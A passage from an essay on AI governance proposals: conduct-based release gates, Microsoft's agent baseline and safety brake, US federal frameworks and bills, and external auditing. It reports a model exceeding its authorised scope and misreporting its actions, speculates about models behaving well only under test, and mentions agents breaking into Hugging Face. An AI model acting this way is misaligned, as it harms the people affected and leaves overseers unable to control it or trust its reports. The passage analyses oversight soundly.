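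This combination has a weakness, because preparation is easy to neglect. Outsiders can easily see a missed release date, but they may not notice that a company has assigned two people to a project that needs twenty. A company may also prepare for the wrong attack, as Karnofsky fears Anthropic partly did with its ASL-3 security. Preparations that help against many kinds of attack, such as keeping tested backups, are a safer choice than a defence against one predicted method.

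### Release gates based on conduct

A developer can also decide whether to release a model based on how it behaves, regardless of its capabilities. OpenAI did this in September 2026, when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. Kanchwala (2026) reports in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* that people had expected the model to power ChatGPT and OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, from October.

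OpenAI confirmed on 28 September that it would not release its newest model because it "didn’t quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had done worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one on staying within the authorised scope of a task and the other on reporting what it had done.

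A capability threshold would probably not have produced this decision. OpenAI had already released GPT-6 Astra with safeguards for a model at the Critical level in cybersecurity, so capability alone did not prevent a release. The newer model was more likely to exceed its instructions and less likely to report accurately when it had done so, which makes it harder for people to notice mistakes in time to undo them. The decision is good evidence that a company will give up a planned release because of a model's conduct.

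In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) credits OpenAI for the decision but argues that a private company shouldn't be responsible for it. OpenAI chose the tests and the standard, judged the results and bore the cost of the delay. A company short of money, or one whose rival had just released a better model, might have judged the same results differently.

A model that suspects it is in a conduct test could pass by behaving well, then act differently in use. Comparing each model with its predecessor can also let standards slip gradually, which a fixed standard avoids. If a company allowed each release to break the rules 5% more often than the last, the rate would rise by 63% over ten releases (1.05^10 ≈ 1.63).

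A release gate also doesn't restrict how a model is used inside the company. The research model that caused most of the damage in the Hugging Face break-in was never meant for release, so no release gate would have stopped it. OpenAI has proposed requiring safety documents before a frontier training run continues, which would apply earlier than a release gate. Its draft guidelines cover technical safeguards, operating practices and investigations of misalignment. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star", and accepts that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

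### What do the late-2026 proposals add?

Microsoft's proposals combine capability thresholds with a baseline that would apply to every agent without an assessment of its capabilities. Each agent would have its own identity, an accountable owner, a defined purpose and permissions limited to its task. Controls outside the model would enforce those limits and keep records that others could verify.

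Other parts of the plan do depend on capability. Governments would have to test the most advanced models before release. Legislation would also authorize them in advance to impose stricter measures in stages, from requests for information to limits on computing power, so a government that discovered a danger wouldn't have to pass a new law before acting.

For high-consequence systems, Microsoft also wants a safety brake under external control that could pause, isolate or terminate unauthorised activity. An agent would find it harder to disable a brake controlled by another organisation than one on its own network. But a brake works only after someone notices a problem. The agents that broke into Hugging Face spread through its servers in under 13 hours, so a brake that took a day to apply would have been too late.

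The proposal for mandatory testing has two gaps. A test before release wouldn't cover a research model that the company keeps for itself, although the separate limits on automated research might. If the duty applies only to models at the frontier, a model six months behind could be exempt despite being as dangerous as an earlier model that had to pass. For those models, the plan relies on customer checks and better defences. Microsoft sells cloud computing and identity software, so it would profit from some of the rules it recommends. That isn't a reason to reject them, since least privilege has much older and more independent support.

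*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a November proposal for US federal policy, relies much more on thresholds. It has no named author or organisation, so readers can't tell whose interests it reflects. Under the proposal, federal agencies would set common hazard levels for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and specify the safeguards for each level. Independent federal examiners would work inside the leading companies, with full access to their models and facilities. Defence contractors would have to test AI before deployment and disclose known risks. Companies that knowingly concealed serious risks could be liable for the harm.

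"Critical" now means different things at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and a common scale would fix that. Examiners who watched the work as it happened might also have questioned OpenAI's decision to continue its tests after the June alert. These are substantial advantages over letting each company set and judge its own thresholds.

The comparison with nuclear safety is weaker. A nuclear facility's hazard category depends largely on how much radioactive material it holds, which inspectors can measure. No equivalent quantity exists for an AI model, and a new scaffold can make a model more dangerous after an examiner has classified it. The agencies would also have six months to publish the scale, and if ability doubled every four months, the newest models would be almost three times as capable by then.

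A government could reduce these problems by setting demanding requirements at the lowest level of the scale. If every frontier model had to run with narrow permissions and independent logs, misclassifying one would do less damage.

Congress is considering similar ideas. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the MONITOR Act, the FRONTIER Act and a draft of the SAFE AI Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to run evaluations, and would let the government block dangerous models. Under the MONITOR Act, a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model. All three would let states keep or add stricter rules.

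### What could an outside auditor check?

Auditors can more easily check whether a company has applied a safeguard than whether it has judged a model's capability correctly. The table treats these two checks separately for each combination.

| Combination | What an auditor could check | What would remain a judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline with additions | Whether every system has the baseline, and whether the additions were running by the promised date | Whether the company judged the model's capability correctly |
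| Access that widens on evidence | Who has access, who approved each increase, and what evidence they had at the time | Whether good conduct with narrow access predicts good conduct with wider access |
| Early preparation | The date of each alert, the staff and money assigned, and whether a drill activated the safeguards in time | Whether the alert level was low enough |
| Conduct gate | Whether the company set the tests and pass marks before seeing the results, and whether it reported every run | Whether the model behaves the same way outside tests |

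An auditor can check a baseline by ordinary sampling. Suppose a company runs 10,000 agents and the auditor picks 59 at random. If all 59 have the right permissions, the auditor can be 95% confident that fewer than about 5% of the agents lack them. An auditor can't sample a capability finding in the same way, because there is only one model and the dispute is about how to interpret its results.

For a conduct gate, the auditor should also run tests that the company hasn't seen. For GPT-6.1 Astra, an auditor could have compared the two failed evaluations with the results for earlier models, then checked that GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November, had to meet the same standard.

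Outsiders can't reliably check what leading AI companies claim about safety and security, according to a report on auditing by Brundage and colleagues (2026). That may soon change in the United States. Hashim and colleagues report that a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

An auditor who depends on a company for work may hesitate to criticise it. In September, more than 100 people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter about evaluators who work inside AI companies. They want evaluators to keep full editorial control, have no other significant business with the companies, and receive no payment that depends on the findings. They also want companies to admit several evaluation organisations and let them publish their disagreements, which would help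 most with the judgements in the table's last column.

The FRONTIER Act would put some of this into law. Under the version that Rep. Trahan's office (2026) summarised in July, a federal official would license independent verifiers, and each very large developer would have to retain one to assess whether its framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards kept catastrophic risk acceptably low. Companies could face civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. Licensing would let the government remove a lenient verifier, but developers would still choose which licensed verifier to hire. A regulator could weaken the incentive to be lenient by assigning verifiers itself.
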